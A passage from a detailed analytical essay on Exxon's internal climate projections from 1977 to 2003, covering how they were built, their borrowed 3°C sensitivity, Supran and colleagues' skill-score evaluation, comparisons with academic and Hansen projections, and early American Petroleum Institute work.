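Supran and colleagues read almost the same figure, 1.3°C, from a chart in the 1982 briefing. They compared concentrations of 450 and 600 parts per million because Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, had said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show how their effects would differ.

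The two figures agree because the planners' results follow the same formula. A table in the briefing projects warming after 1979 of 1.25°C at 450 parts per million in 2030, 1.84°C at 516 in 2050 and 3.09°C at 688 in 2090. The expression 3 × log₂(C/337) reproduces every temperature in the table to within about a hundredth of a degree. The planners assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, and worked out the rest in proportion, without calculating the forcing separately.

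The planners also left out the oceans, so each temperature in their table is the one the planet would eventually reach at that concentration. They noted that the actual warming would probably lag about 20 years behind. Their model is therefore an energy balance model with H set to zero, which can be run on a pocket calculator.

The planners also calculated how much less warming there would be if the world found enough new oil and gas to do without synthetic fuels. Warming by 2080 would fall only from 2.78 to 2.61°C, a useful finding for a company that had recently been campaigning for synthetic fuels. Exxon did the fuel forecast, the carbon arithmetic and the comparison of fuels itself, but the link between carbon dioxide and temperature depended on one number from outside the company.

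### Where the 3°C came from

In a model like this, the modeller supplies the climate sensitivity rather than calculating it. The planners took their value from general circulation models built by academic and government scientists. In 1979 a National Research Council panel led by Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reviewed these models and estimated the sensitivity at 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. The panel also thought the models underestimated how much heat the deep ocean would absorb, and that this absorption could delay the warming by a few decades.

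Exxon adopted the figure before its own modellers had any results. Shaw and a colleague, P. P. McCall, used it in the company's forecast of December 1980, and it appears again in the draft position statement of May 1981, according to Climate Files. Shaw and McCall also mentioned calculations that gave only about 0.25°C for a doubling, but added that other scientists did not think highly of those calculations. An oil company looking for reassurance could have given them more emphasis.

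The planners did make one attempt to narrow the range themselves. They reasoned that natural fluctuations could hide up to 0.5°C of warming, and that most scientists did not think a greenhouse signal had yet emerged from them. If so, the warming since the Industrial Revolution could not be much more than 0.5°C, which limited how high the sensitivity could be. The limit depended on how much carbon dioxide the air had held before industrialisation. Scientists disagreed about this, and the planners tried both 265 and 295 parts per million. If the air had started at 295 and the warming had just reached 0.5°C in 1979, then

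S = 0.5 / log₂(337/295) ≈ 2.6°C.

If the air had started with 265 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and warming would not reach 0.5°C until 2000, when the planners expected 375 parts per million, then S, the warming from one doubling, would be only about 1.0°C. The planners reported these results as a range of 1.3 to 3.1°C. Their figures are higher because they counted all the warming from pre-industrial times until carbon dioxide reached twice its 1979 level, which is more than one doubling. They described the range as "considerably lower" than the accepted 1.5 to 4.5°C and gave it as their best estimate in the briefing's opening summary.

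This reasoning works only if temperature responds to carbon dioxide at once, but the planners expected a lag of about 20 years. If the oceans warm slowly, a planet with a high sensitivity would also have shown little warming by 1982. Still, the planners' own range for the sensitivity was lower than the academics', as Michaels's version of the funding claim would predict. It was one rough calculation by people who were not climate modellers, so it is weak evidence, but managers who read only the summary would have seen this range and not the 3°C used for the chart.

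### The modelling team

Exxon's climate modellers worked separately, in its corporate research laboratories. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* reports that the company recruited them from universities. Brian Flannery, an expert in mathematical modelling, joined in 1980 from Harvard, where he had been an associate professor of astronomy. Andrew Callegari, a mathematics professor at New York University, joined at about the same time and replaced Shaw as head of the carbon dioxide research in 1981.

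Callegari then asked Martin Hoffert, an old colleague at New York University, to help with the modelling as a consultant. Hoffert was already worried about carbon dioxide and had projected how it would spread through the atmosphere in a 1970s article, which the 1982 briefing lists in its bibliography. He was glad to be asked, and later told Inside Climate News that there were "no divisions, no agendas" and that the group kept politics apart from the science.

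From the start, Exxon intended to work with academics. In the 1978 letter on Cooper's letterhead, Shaw wrote that the company would work closely with a university and the government because the subject was so complex and Exxon's results needed to fit into global weather models. He was writing about the ocean measurements, but the modelling team followed the same plan.

### Roger Cohen's letter

The team's first important result concerned a proposal that would have suited Exxon. In 1979 Reginald Newell, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Thomas Dopplick of the US Air Force had argued that climate sensitivity was less than about 1°C. Newell pointed to geological evidence that the temperature of equatorial seas had hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years. He thought this was because most of any extra heat reaching the tropics evaporates water instead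 of raising the temperature. If the same process limited warming across the globe, carbon dioxide would be a far smaller problem.

Exxon's modellers put this mechanism, which Newell called evaporative buffering, into a simple climate model. On 2 September 1982 Cohen reported the results to Alvin Natkin, in the company's science and technology office. Cohen agreed with Newell that evaporation would hold down temperatures near the equator, but wrote that the polar regions would warm more to compensate, keeping the global average well within the accepted range. The distribution of the warming also matched estimates for a prehistoric period when the Earth was much hotter. Cohen concluded that the team's results were "in accord with the scientific consensus", citing in a footnote a National Research Council report published that year.

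In his affidavit, Anderson accuses Massachusetts of quoting Cohen on the consensus while leaving out his warning that it was "not unanimous". Cohen does give that warning, and says that several scientists openly questioned the models. But he immediately calls Newell's idea one of the most serious challenges, then explains why his own team had found that it did not reduce the global warming. The full passage makes Cohen look more confident in the consensus.

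The test has limits. In a simple model, the heat lost to space usually rises in proportion to temperature at every latitude. The planet then has to warm by the same average amount to balance a given forcing, however the warming is distributed, so if the tropics warm less, the poles must warm more. This is a sound argument against Newell, because the energy has to escape somewhere. But the size of the average depends on how much more heat the model planet loses for each degree of warming, which the modellers have to assume or take from other work. If Exxon's model worked this way, it could show that evaporation in the tropics was no reason to abandon 3°C, but not, without other evidence, that 3°C was correct. The comparison with a warmer prehistoric climate gives the result some support from outside the models.

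Cohen described the team's agreement with other scientists as a finding that would also be useful to Exxon. He wrote that the research would give the company "the credentials required to speak with authority". The timetable he enclosed shows that the team worked closely with academics and that the company carefully controlled what it released. Hoffert, listed in the timetable as "our collaborator", was to speak about the model at a Department of Energy meeting in West Virginia that September, but without the carbon dioxide calculations. Flannery would present those in October at a symposium that the Exxon Foundation was helping to fund. The team planned to send a paper on the model to the *Journal of Geophysical Research* if the company gave formal clearance, so Exxon could have blocked or delayed unwelcome results. According to Inside Climate News, the team later published its findings in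 at least three peer-reviewed papers, two with Hoffert and one by Flannery alone.

In February 1984 Callegari told colleagues that the validity of climate models was "not established", and that modellers had to make many approximations because the carbon cycle and the climate were so complex.

### The 1985 model

The main scientific contribution of Exxon's modellers was their treatment of the oceans, which the planners had left out in 1982. Hoffert and Flannery represented the world's oceans as a single column of water. In such a model heat from the surface slowly mixes downwards, while cold water that has sunk near the poles rises through the rest of the column. If z is depth, the temperature θ of the water changes according to

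∂θ/∂t = κ × ∂²θ/∂z² + w × ∂θ/∂z.

Here κ measures how fast heat mixes downwards and w is the speed at which the cold water rises. Modellers call this an upwelling-diffusion model. It replaces the fixed layer of water in the simplest energy balance model with an ocean that can keep absorbing heat for centuries. With a larger κ, heat mixes down faster and the surface warms more slowly. The modeller still has to choose the climate sensitivity, but can now calculate how much of the eventual warming will have occurred by a given year.

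Flannery used the model in a 1985 internal update for Exxon, in which he called the company's climate modelling "sophisticated" and "state of the art". That year he and Hoffert also published it as a chapter in *Projecting the Climatic Effects of Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, a US Department of Energy volume. They calculated that by 2000 the Earth would have warmed by 1°C since the Industrial Revolution, and that it would warm by another 2 to 5°C over the following hundred years. One of the chapter's projections later received the highest accuracy score of all 16.

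Fifteen scientists wrote the volume, and Flannery was the only one from industry. Its editor, Michael MacCracken, already knew him. Hasemyer and Cushman (2015) report in *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* that MacCracken chaired a 1981 Department of Energy workshop at Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, where Flannery sat on a panel with James Hansen, a NASA scientist who was about to publish one of the best-known early warnings of global warming. They add that MacCracken edited some of the Exxon researchers' reports and co-wrote some. So Exxon's best-known projection came from a model that a university professor helped build, and it first appeared in print in a government report alongside chapters by the scientists whose work it is supposed to confirm.

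### The origins of the 16 projections

Exxon's scientists copied four of the 16 projections from outside sources. The earliest is in Black's 1977 briefing and assumed that carbon dioxide would double by 2050. Its date is slightly uncertain because Black spoke from slides, without a script, and dictated the text only after giving an updated version the following May (Black, 1978, *The Greenhouse Effect*). R. L. Mastracchio reused the projection in a 1979 document that Climate Files lists as *Controlling Atmospheric CO2*.

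Black also showed the committee a graph by the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr., published four months before the briefing. The graph showed that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Supran and colleagues left it out of the 16 because its time scale was too long for them to read the projected warming accurately. Outside research evidently reached Exxon's directors quickly, well before the company had any models to compare it with.

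Another copied projection appears in Shaw and McCall's December 1980 forecast and again near the end of the 1982 briefing. Cohen and his colleagues used a third on 24 August 1982, when they discussed their climate research with Exxon's head office. Even while reporting on their own model, they relied on someone else's projection of future temperature, which Callegari used again in 1984. The fourth comes from the technical summary of the IPCC's 2001 report, by Albritton and colleagues, which had an ExxonMobil scientist among its many authors.

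The other 12 projections are in-house but come from only three models. As far as Supran and colleagues know, Exxon's staff produced the 1982 chart alone. Seven projections come from the model that Hoffert and Flannery published in 1985, four of them in Flannery's internal update and three in the Department of Energy chapter. Several differ only in how much carbon dioxide they assume, because Supran and colleagues counted runs with high, low and central carbon dioxide forecasts as separate projections.

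The last four in-house projections come from the Integrated Science Model, which Haroon Kheshgi of Exxon developed with Atul Jain, Donald Wuebbles and other academics in the 1990s. It links separate models of the carbon cycle, the chemistry of other greenhouse gases, radiative forcing, temperature and sea level. Jain, Kheshgi and Wuebbles presented a projection from it at a conference in Cincinnati in 1994. Kheshgi and colleagues published another in 1997, and Kheshgi and Jain published two more in 2003.

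| Date | Where the projection appears | Number | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Black's talk; Mastracchio's document | 1 | Outside source |
| 1980–82 | Shaw and McCall's forecast; the briefing that Glaser sent out | 1 | Outside source |
| 1982–84 | Main chart in the same briefing; a talk by Shaw | 1 | Exxon's staff, apparently alone, with a sensitivity from outside |
| 1982–84 | August 1982 meeting; a talk by Callegari | 1 | Outside source |
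| 1985 | Flannery's internal update | 4 | Flannery and Hoffert's model |
| 1985 | Department of Energy chapter | 3 | Flannery and Hoffert's model |
| 1994 | Conference paper by Jain, Kheshgi and Wuebbles | 1 | Integrated Science Model, Exxon with academics |
| 1997 | Paper by Kheshgi and colleagues | 1 | Integrated Science Model, Exxon with academics |
| 2001 | IPCC technical summary | 1 | Outside source |
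| 2003 | Paper by Kheshgi and Jain | 2 | Integrated Science Model, Exxon with academics |

### Corroboration or inheritance?

Supran and colleagues argue that Exxon's scientists built their own models, usually with academic co-authors, rather than simply rerunning existing ones, and that these models "independently corroborated" the findings of other climate scientists. A good deal of evidence supports this. Flannery came from astronomy and Callegari from mathematics, so neither had spent his career absorbing the assumptions of climatology or competing for its grants. The team tested the most promising argument for a low climate sensitivity and reported to head office that it did not change the global result. The 1982 briefing used a fuel consumption forecast that did not come from a university, and the 1985 model added a serious treatment of the oceans.

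Apart from the 1982 chart, Exxon produced all its in-house projections with academics, so the projections were not fully independent of the research they were meant to corroborate. Hoffert already believed that carbon dioxide was dangerous when Exxon approached him. A defender of the funding claim could say that Exxon's results matched the consensus because the company hired someone who already shared it. But Exxon chose him, its own employees did the work with him, and the company had to clear the results. This is good evidence against the charge that climate scientists invent their findings for money, but weaker evidence against shared error, because a mistake in Hoffert's assumptions could have passed into Exxon's model without anyone being dishonest.

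Any competent team would use the same measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and the same physics of infrared radiation, so the two groups' sharing them is no reason for suspicion. Lindzen and Michaels do not base their case on errors in either. They dispute the climate sensitivity, where Exxon's work was least independent. Exxon was using the Charney panel's 3°C by 1980, two years before Cohen reported that his team's results agreed with it. Exxon's planners built that figure into the 1982 projection, so the projection could not have disagreed with it.

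Supran and colleagues compared the company's 16 projections with 18 from academic and government scientists, and two projections appear in both sets. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis without those two, and again with only the 12 in-house projections. This answers the objection that Exxon's projections look good only because the company copied other people's charts. It does not show that Exxon reached its estimate of climate sensitivity independently, since the 12 in-house projections also drew on the borrowed 3°C figure and the work of academic co-authors. How much these shared origins weaken the evidence depends partly on what one thinks the company would have reported if its scientists had disagreed.

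Two pieces of Exxon's own work bear more directly on climate sensitivity. The company's planners estimated it from the lack of detectable warming and got a value below the consensus range, but they had ignored how the oceans delay warming. Its modellers, working with a professor from New York University, tested Newell's idea and got a value within the consensus range.

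## How accurate were the projections?

Exxon's modellers took their estimates of climate sensitivity from academics, so the two groups could have shared a mistake. Neither group knew what temperatures later decades would bring, so those temperatures are a check on both. Supran and colleagues compared Exxon's 16 reported projections with measured temperatures up to 2019, using methods that other researchers had already applied to academic and government projections.

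### Which projections they could test

"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" covers 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers. A document qualified for analysis only if it gave a series of future temperatures along with the carbon dioxide concentrations, or other radiative forcing, that would produce them. Twelve documents qualified: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003.

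This rule left out some of what Exxon's staff believed. For example, the chart in the 1982 briefing has a score, but the planners' low best estimate in the same briefing does not, because it was a single range rather than a series of temperatures.

Supran and colleagues compared each projection with measured temperatures from its year of publication to 2019, or to the last year projected if that came earlier. They averaged five historical records to get the measured temperatures.

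### Warming per decade and warming per unit of forcing

The simpler of their two tests compares warming over time. They fitted one straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the measured ones, then compared the slopes in °C per decade. The result depends on both how well a modeller understands the climate's response to carbon dioxide and how well they guess future emissions. A modeller who understood the physics perfectly but expected too much coal burning would do badly.

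The other test allows for wrong guesses about emissions. It compares the implied transient climate response (iTCR), which is the warming for each unit of radiative forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

iTCR = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

ΔT is the change in temperature over the period and ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing. If the planet warms by 0.18°C in a decade and forcing grows by 0.37 watts per square metre, the iTCR is 1.8°C. A model that projected twice as much forcing and twice as much warming would have the same iTCR, so it would pass this forcing test but fail the temperature test.

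Many of the Exxon documents projected warming from carbon dioxide alone, but other greenhouse gases also warm the planet and some pollutants cool it. Supran and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because these other influences have roughly cancelled out over the past 150 years.

For both tests, they counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. The interval allows for scatter in the temperatures and any error bars in the original document. For example, a graph might project 0.23°C per decade when the measured rate is 0.18 ± 0.04. If the graph has no error bars, the difference is 0.05 ± 0.04, which excludes zero, so the projection fails. If it has error bars of ± 0.06, the uncertainty in the difference grows to √(0.04² + 0.06²), or about 0.07, and the projection passes.

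The skill score ignores error bars and measures how close the central projection came:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no warming).

The errors here are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight. For straight lines that start from the same point, the calculation needs only the slopes. In the example it gives

1 − |0.23 − 0.18| / 0.18 ≈ 0.72,

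or about 72 per cent. A projection of 0.13°C per decade would get the same score, because it misses by the same amount in the other direction. Projecting exactly twice the real warming scores zero, the same as projecting none.

### The results

On the temperature test, 10 of the 16 projections were consistent with the measurements. Of the other six, two projected too much warming and four too little. On the forcing test, 12 of the 16 were consistent.

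News reports usually said that 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. Both ends of that range come from the temperature test, although Supran and colleagues say that the figure depends on the metric. Ten of the 16 projections pass the test, which is 63 per cent. Two graphs from 1985 each show three projections, for low, central and high carbon dioxide. If each graph counts as one result, the total falls to 12 and ten pass, which is 83 per cent. The forcing test gives 75 per cent with either count (12 of 16 or 9 of 12).

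The average skill score was 67 per cent on both tests. For the 12 in-house projections alone it was 72 per cent on the temperature test and 75 per cent on the forcing test. Individual scores varied a great deal:

| Projection | Skill, temperature test | Skill, forcing test |
|---|---|---|
| 1977, Black (copied) | −22% | −49% |
| 1980, Shaw and McCall (copied) | 73% | 49% |
| 1982, planners' chart | 82% | 37% |
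| 1982, Cohen's meeting with head office (copied) | 70% | 90% |
| 1985, Flannery's update (four projections) | 46 to 87% | 69 to 90% |
| 1985, Hoffert and Flannery, low carbon dioxide | 64% | 77% |
| 1985, Hoffert and Flannery, central | 99% | 89% |
| 1985, Hoffert and Flannery, high carbon dioxide | 28% | 92% |
| 1994, Jain and others | 97% | 89% |
| 1997, Kheshgi and others | 93% | 34% |
| 2001, IPCC (copied) | 84% | 81% |
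| 2003, Kheshgi and Jain (two projections) | 56 and 72% | 85 and 88% |

(Where the first score appears as 22 per cent, a minus sign has dropped out. Its uncertainty range is −55 to −4, and the average comes to 67 only if the score is −22.)

The 1977 projection, the first estimate Exxon's directors heard, was the least accurate. Black had taken it from outside the company. Its score of −22 per cent means that it projected about 2.2 times as much warming as occurred.

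Hoffert and Flannery's central projection scored 99 per cent, the figure that press coverage picked out, but this was partly luck. The same model, in the same chapter, scored 28 per cent with a high forecast of carbon dioxide and 64 per cent with a low one. On the forcing test, which removes the effect of those forecasts, the three versions scored between 77 and 92 per cent, and the high one scored highest of all 16. These results suggest that the model's physics was good and that one of its three carbon dioxide forecasts happened to be nearly perfect. RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, similarly called the success of the most accurate early academic projection, published by J. S. Sawyer in 1972, "somewhat fortuitous".

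### The early projections on their own

Projections made in 2003 are less impressive than those made in 1980. By 2003 the world had been warming noticeably for years, so anyone could have beaten the assumption of no warming by extending the recent trend. In the 1970s that assumption was a serious alternative, since scientists thought the world had been cooling for the past few decades. The later projections also cover short periods, in which natural variation in temperature can easily obscure the trend. For example, the 1997 projection ends in 2010, and its uncertainty range on the forcing test is −43 to 80 per cent.

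Supran and colleagues do not give a separate average for the early projections, but one can be calculated from their scores. The 11 projections from 1977 to 1985 average about 61 per cent on the temperature test, compared with about 80 per cent for the five later ones. The eight early projections that Exxon made in-house average about 68 per cent. Black's copied projection accounts for much of the difference, and without it the early average rises to 69 per cent.

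Exxon's early projections were respectably accurate, though a little less so than the headline average. They matter most for the funding claim because Exxon made them before governments had begun to discuss limits on emissions and before warming was obvious.

### Two errors that cancelled out

The planners' 1982 chart, now the best known of Exxon's projections, scored 82 per cent on the temperature test but narrowly failed the consistency rule. Both graphs that failed the temperature test lacked error bars, so a fairly small miss was enough to fail them, while less accurate projections with error bars passed.

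The chart's score falls to 37 per cent on the forcing test. The planners had left out the oceans, so their iTCR was the same as their climate sensitivity, 3°C. The score implies that this was 63 per cent too high and that the real figure was about 1.8°C. The chart projected much more warming per unit of forcing than had occurred by 2019.

The planners' projection still warmed at about the right rate, so its forcing must have grown too slowly. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found the same two errors in several academic projections from the 1970s (*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, 2020). Those modellers left out the delay caused by the oceans, which made warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. The planners seem to have repeated both mistakes, and got a good answer partly because the mistakes offset each other.

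Hoffert and Flannery's model included the oceans and did well on both tests, which is better evidence that somebody at Exxon understood the physics.

### Were academic projections any better?

Hausfather and colleagues had already scored the academic and government projections, and Supran and colleagues took their tests from this work. The 18 projections date from 1970 to 2007. Fourteen come from 11 papers, and the other four from the IPCC's first four reports. The comparison ends in 2017. The projections averaged 69 per cent on both the temperature test and the forcing test, almost the same as Exxon's 67. Their average projected warming was 0.19 ± 0.03°C per decade, compared with 0.20 ± 0.04°C for Exxon's. Leaving out the two projections that appear in both sets makes a negligible difference.

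The close match between the averages counts against Michaels. If he were right, Exxon's projections should have been lower than the academics', but they were very slightly higher. However, the difference is only 0.01°C per decade, with a combined error margin of about ± 0.05, so academics could have been projecting up to 0.04°C per decade more than Exxon, or about a fifth of the projected warming. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest exaggeration, though probably not a large one.

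The academic projections can also be checked directly against observed temperatures. Hausfather and colleagues set aside the IPCC's 2007 report, which covered too short a period, and found that 10 of the remaining 17 projections were consistent with observations on the temperature test. Four were too warm and three too cool. On the forcing test, 14 were consistent, two were too high and one was too low. They found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. Most of the projections overestimated future carbon dioxide levels, some by as much as 40 parts per million, but that error came from assumptions about economies and fuel use.

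The comparison may slightly understate the models' accuracy. The models calculate air temperature everywhere, while the measured records use water temperature for the oceans, and the water warms more slowly than the air. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference makes the models' trends look about 7 per cent too high.

Supran and colleagues go further than saying the two groups were equal and describe Exxon's own models as "especially skillful". The scores do not really support that for the early years. Hausfather and colleagues scored four academic projections made between 1977 and 1985: one by the economist William Nordhaus, one by Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, and two by James Hansen's group at NASA. They average 78 per cent on the temperature test, ten points more than Exxon's in-house projections from the same period. With only four academic projections, the gap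 may mean nothing, but it gives no evidence that Exxon's were better.

### The comparison with James Hansen

In 1988 Hansen told the US Congress that he was 99 per cent confident that people were already warming the planet, and his testimony made front-page news. He presented three projections, each based on a different scenario of future emissions. Their skill scores on the temperature test were 38, 48 and 66 per cent. *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where Rahmstorf works, compares these scores with the average of 72 per cent for Exxon's in-house projections. Axios' *Exxon's climate research accurately projected global warming, study finds* reported that Exxon's projections had been more accurate than Hansen's.

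Exxon's in-house projections did better than Hansen's on the temperature test, but that comparison is rather misleading. Hansen's middle scenario, which he considered the most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54 per cent. According to Hausfather and colleagues, its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (industrial gases such as Freon). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21 per cent due to the model itself, so the scenario scores 79 per cent on the forcing test. His high scenario scored 81 per cent. Both scores are slightly better than the 75 per cent average for Exxon's projections.

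Only the low scenario did badly on the forcing test, with 28 per cent. It held the forcing roughly constant after 2000, and the test works poorly in that case because the planet keeps warming after the forcing stops growing, while the oceans adjust to the earlier increase.

Michaels and Ryan Maue criticised Hansen's projections in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2018 for predicting too much warming. They were right about the temperatures in the two higher scenarios, but the forcing test suggests that most of the excess came from the emissions they assumed. Hansen's two projections from 1981 scored 93 and 77 per cent on temperature. Comparing one group's average with the other's most famous example will usually favour the average.

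### How much the 16 projections can bear

Many of the 16 projections share a model, so their scores are not independent. One way to allow for this is to average the scores within each in-house model first, then average the results. On the temperature test, the planners' chart scores 82 per cent, Hoffert and Flannery's model 66 and the Integrated Science Model 80, for an overall average of 76. On the forcing test, the scores are 37, 81 and 74, for an average of 64. The overall scores remain roughly similar, but they now rest on three models, one of which scored well on temperature partly because its errors cancelled out.

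The shared models also affect the margin of error on Exxon's average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. That margin is two standard errors of the mean, calculated as if the 16 projections were independent. If the number of independent projections is closer to seven (three in-house models and four outside sources), the margin grows to about ± 0.06. Exxon's average would still be clearly incompatible with no warming, but any difference from the academics' projections would be harder to detect.

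Supran and colleagues use the same kind of margin to argue that Exxon's scientists were no more uncertain than anyone else. The margin is ±21 per cent for Exxon and ±16 per cent for the academics. But it measures how precisely the average of a set of projections can be known, not how uncertain the scientists said they were. Exxon's scientists said they were quite uncertain. Cohen reported a range for climate sensitivity of ±50 per cent around the middle.

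Wide ranges like Cohen's also make the consistency rule easier to pass. A projection that covers everything from mild to severe warming will be consistent with nearly any outcome, so 10 passes out of 16 would mean little on their own. The skill scores are a useful second check because error bars do not help them. However, the three graphs and tables that failed the forcing test all projected too much warming, as one would expect from a bias towards alarm, though two of them had no error bars. Public funding would be an odd explanation for such a bias in an oil company's documents, although at least some of the numbers in them came from publicly funded scientists.

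A more serious limit concerns climate sensitivity, the quantity Lindzen and Michaels dispute. Warming over 30 or 40 years depends on both the sensitivity and how quickly the oceans take up heat. A model with a high sensitivity and fast ocean heat uptake can produce the same temperatures by 2019 as one with a lower sensitivity and slower uptake. Accurate projections therefore make a very low sensitivity hard to defend, but they cannot confirm the borrowed figure of 3°C.

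The measured temperatures are still better evidence against shared error than Exxon's agreement with the academics was. If Exxon and the academics had shared a large mistake about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet over the first few decades, the measurements would have revealed it.

### When warming would become visible

Supran and colleagues also looked for estimates of when human-caused warming would stand out from natural fluctuations. They found them in ten internal reports and one published paper, all from 1979 to 1985. In several cases they had to infer the predicted year from the wording. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years.

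The IPCC announced in 1995 that it could detect a human influence on the climate, and it repeated the conclusion with more confidence about five years later. By that standard, Exxon's scientists were right about when the influence would become detectable. But there was no single moment of detection. Hansen was already sure in 1988, and a stricter judge might have waited until after 2000. This success is also not wholly separate from the accuracy of their warming projections, because a team with about the right rate of warming and a sensible figure for natural fluctuations would get the year about right as well.

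Two other findings are weaker. Supran and colleagues credit Exxon with rejecting the idea of a coming ice age, but their evidence is Mitchell's graph, and only about 14 per cent of the papers published between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling. Five studies by company scientists, from 1982 to 2005, imply that people could emit between 251 and 716 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100 and still limit warming to 2°C or carbon dioxide to 550 parts per million. A more recent estimate of 442 to 651 billion tonnes lies inside that range, but the top of the range is almost three times the bottom, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

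### The authors' interests and the company's reply

The funding claim also applies to Supran and colleagues. A grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for part of their work. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Accurately Predicted Global Warming, Years Before Casting Doubt on Climate Science* discloses that the fund has also supported Inside Climate News and organisations that back lawsuits against Exxon. Oreskes had been a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has filed complaints against the company. She and Supran had advised lawyers without charge and helped write court briefs. They state that the firm had no part in the study. Under Wojick and Michaels's definition, a result that helps plaintiffs sue Exxon benefits the funder.

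This is a good reason to check the work, and anyone can recalculate the averages from the individual scores because the data and code are public. The tests came from Hausfather and colleagues, who had developed them for another purpose. The authors' sympathies show more in the presentation. They lead with a range whose upper end depends on a generous way of counting, and they compare Exxon with Hansen's least successful projections. Supran told Axios that the study was "airtight, unimpeachable evidence" that Exxon had predicted global warming accurately. The scores support the claim that the predictions were accurate, but not the claim that the evidence is airtight and unimpeachable.

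ExxonMobil rejected the study without disputing its numbers. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, told Axios that people who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and that critics had recast honest internal debates about policy as a disinformation campaign. He also referred Inside Climate News to a 2019 ruling by a New York judge that cleared the company of misleading investors about climate risks, but that ruling has no bearing on whether the projections were accurate.

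Spitler added that the company's understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community". This is close to what the study found and consistent with the view of Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who told Inside Climate News that Exxon's scientists had clearly been closely involved with the leading research of the time.

### Warming since 2019

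*Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, Supran's (2024) written testimony to a US Senate committee, gave the same figures as the original study. The measurements behind those figures stop in 2019. The world has warmed further since then, and 2023 and 2024 each set a new record for the hottest year.

A few hot years change a four-decade trend only slightly. Suppose the measured rate from 1982 to 2019 was 0.18°C per decade, and the next five years averaged 0.1°C above the old trend line. The rate for the whole period would rise to about 0.19. The score for a projection of 0.23°C per decade would then rise from 72 per cent to about 80, while the score for a projection of 0.15 would fall from 83 per cent to a little under 80. Extra warming therefore raises the scores of projections that had looked too hot, including Black's from 1977, and lowers the scores of those that had looked too cool,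 which made up four of Exxon's six failures on the temperature test.

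## Did other organisations with a stake in fossil fuels reach the same result?

Other fossil fuel companies and trade associations also looked into carbon dioxide, and in most of their known papers they accept that it would warm the planet. This makes it harder for a defender of the funding claim to dismiss Exxon as a lucky case. But these organisations mostly read or paid for summaries of outside research, so they add less to the evidence than their number suggests. A better test came in 2011, when a group of physicists reanalysed the world's thermometer records, partly with money from a foundation whose founder made his fortune in oil refining.

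### The American Petroleum Institute's consultants

The American Petroleum Institute's (API) work on carbon dioxide grew out of its work on smog. By the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit had traced Los Angeles smog to cars and petrol. The oil industry's Smoke and Fumes Committee gave one of his critics, Harold Johnston, a contract at the Stanford Research Institute to disprove the theory, but Johnston concluded that it was right. According to the Center for International Environmental Law's *Smoke Fumes*, the institute then postponed Johnston's presentation to its board and ended his consultancy, and a 1954 industry account of the research left out his result.

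In 1968 Robinson and Robbins, two scientists at the same institute, gave the API a report titled *Sources, abundance, and fate of gaseous atmospheric pollutants*. They wrote that significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000 and that the damage to the environment could be severe. In their abstract, they describe the part on carbon dioxide as "only a brief review of the current state of thinking". Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar* traces most of that part to a 1965 paper by President Johnson's science advisers.

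A supplement in 1969 gave numbers. Robinson and Robbins expected 370 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, with 0.5°C of warming, and 2.36°C if the concentration reached 600. They relied on a model by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, two government scientists, who had published the figure of 2.36°C for a doubling from 300 to 600 parts per million. The air held about 320 in the mid-1960s, and

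2.36 × log₂(370/320) ≈ 0.49°C,

so the borrowed figure is enough to produce the warming they gave for 2000. Their own contribution was the forecast of 370, which was almost exactly right. The world did warm by about 0.5°C between 1965 and 2000, but a calculation like this has the same two offsetting errors as Exxon's 1982 chart, so its accuracy was partly luck.

Robinson was more cautious in public. At the World Petroleum Congress in Moscow in 1971, he said the simple conclusion that the atmosphere would become significantly warmer did not seem justified.

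### The task force of 1979 to 1983

The API then formed a task force of scientists and engineers from nearly every large American oil company. Its former director, James Nelson, told Inside Climate News for *Exxon's Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too* that many members doubted people could change the climate much. Texaco ran a small modelling team, but no projection from it is publicly known.

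The American Petroleum Institute (API) did no climate research of its own. Raymond Campion of Exxon had advised against it, partly because, if an API study found no serious problem, "the results would be greeted with skepticism".

In February 1980 the American Petroleum Institute's task force heard from John Laurmann, a consultant from Stanford University. *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980) includes his slides, which projected 1°C of warming by 2005 ("barely noticeable"), 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects". He also described the error in climate modelling as very large. His dates assumed growth of 3 per cent a year, which was too fast. He expected carbon dioxide to double by 2038, but in 2026 the air held only about 430 parts per million.

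The minutes list only three task force members as present at this meeting, which writers often cite as proof that the industry knew. The three came from Sohio, Texaco and Exxon, and the Exxon member, Henry Shaw, already knew the subject well and had suggested inviting Laurmann.

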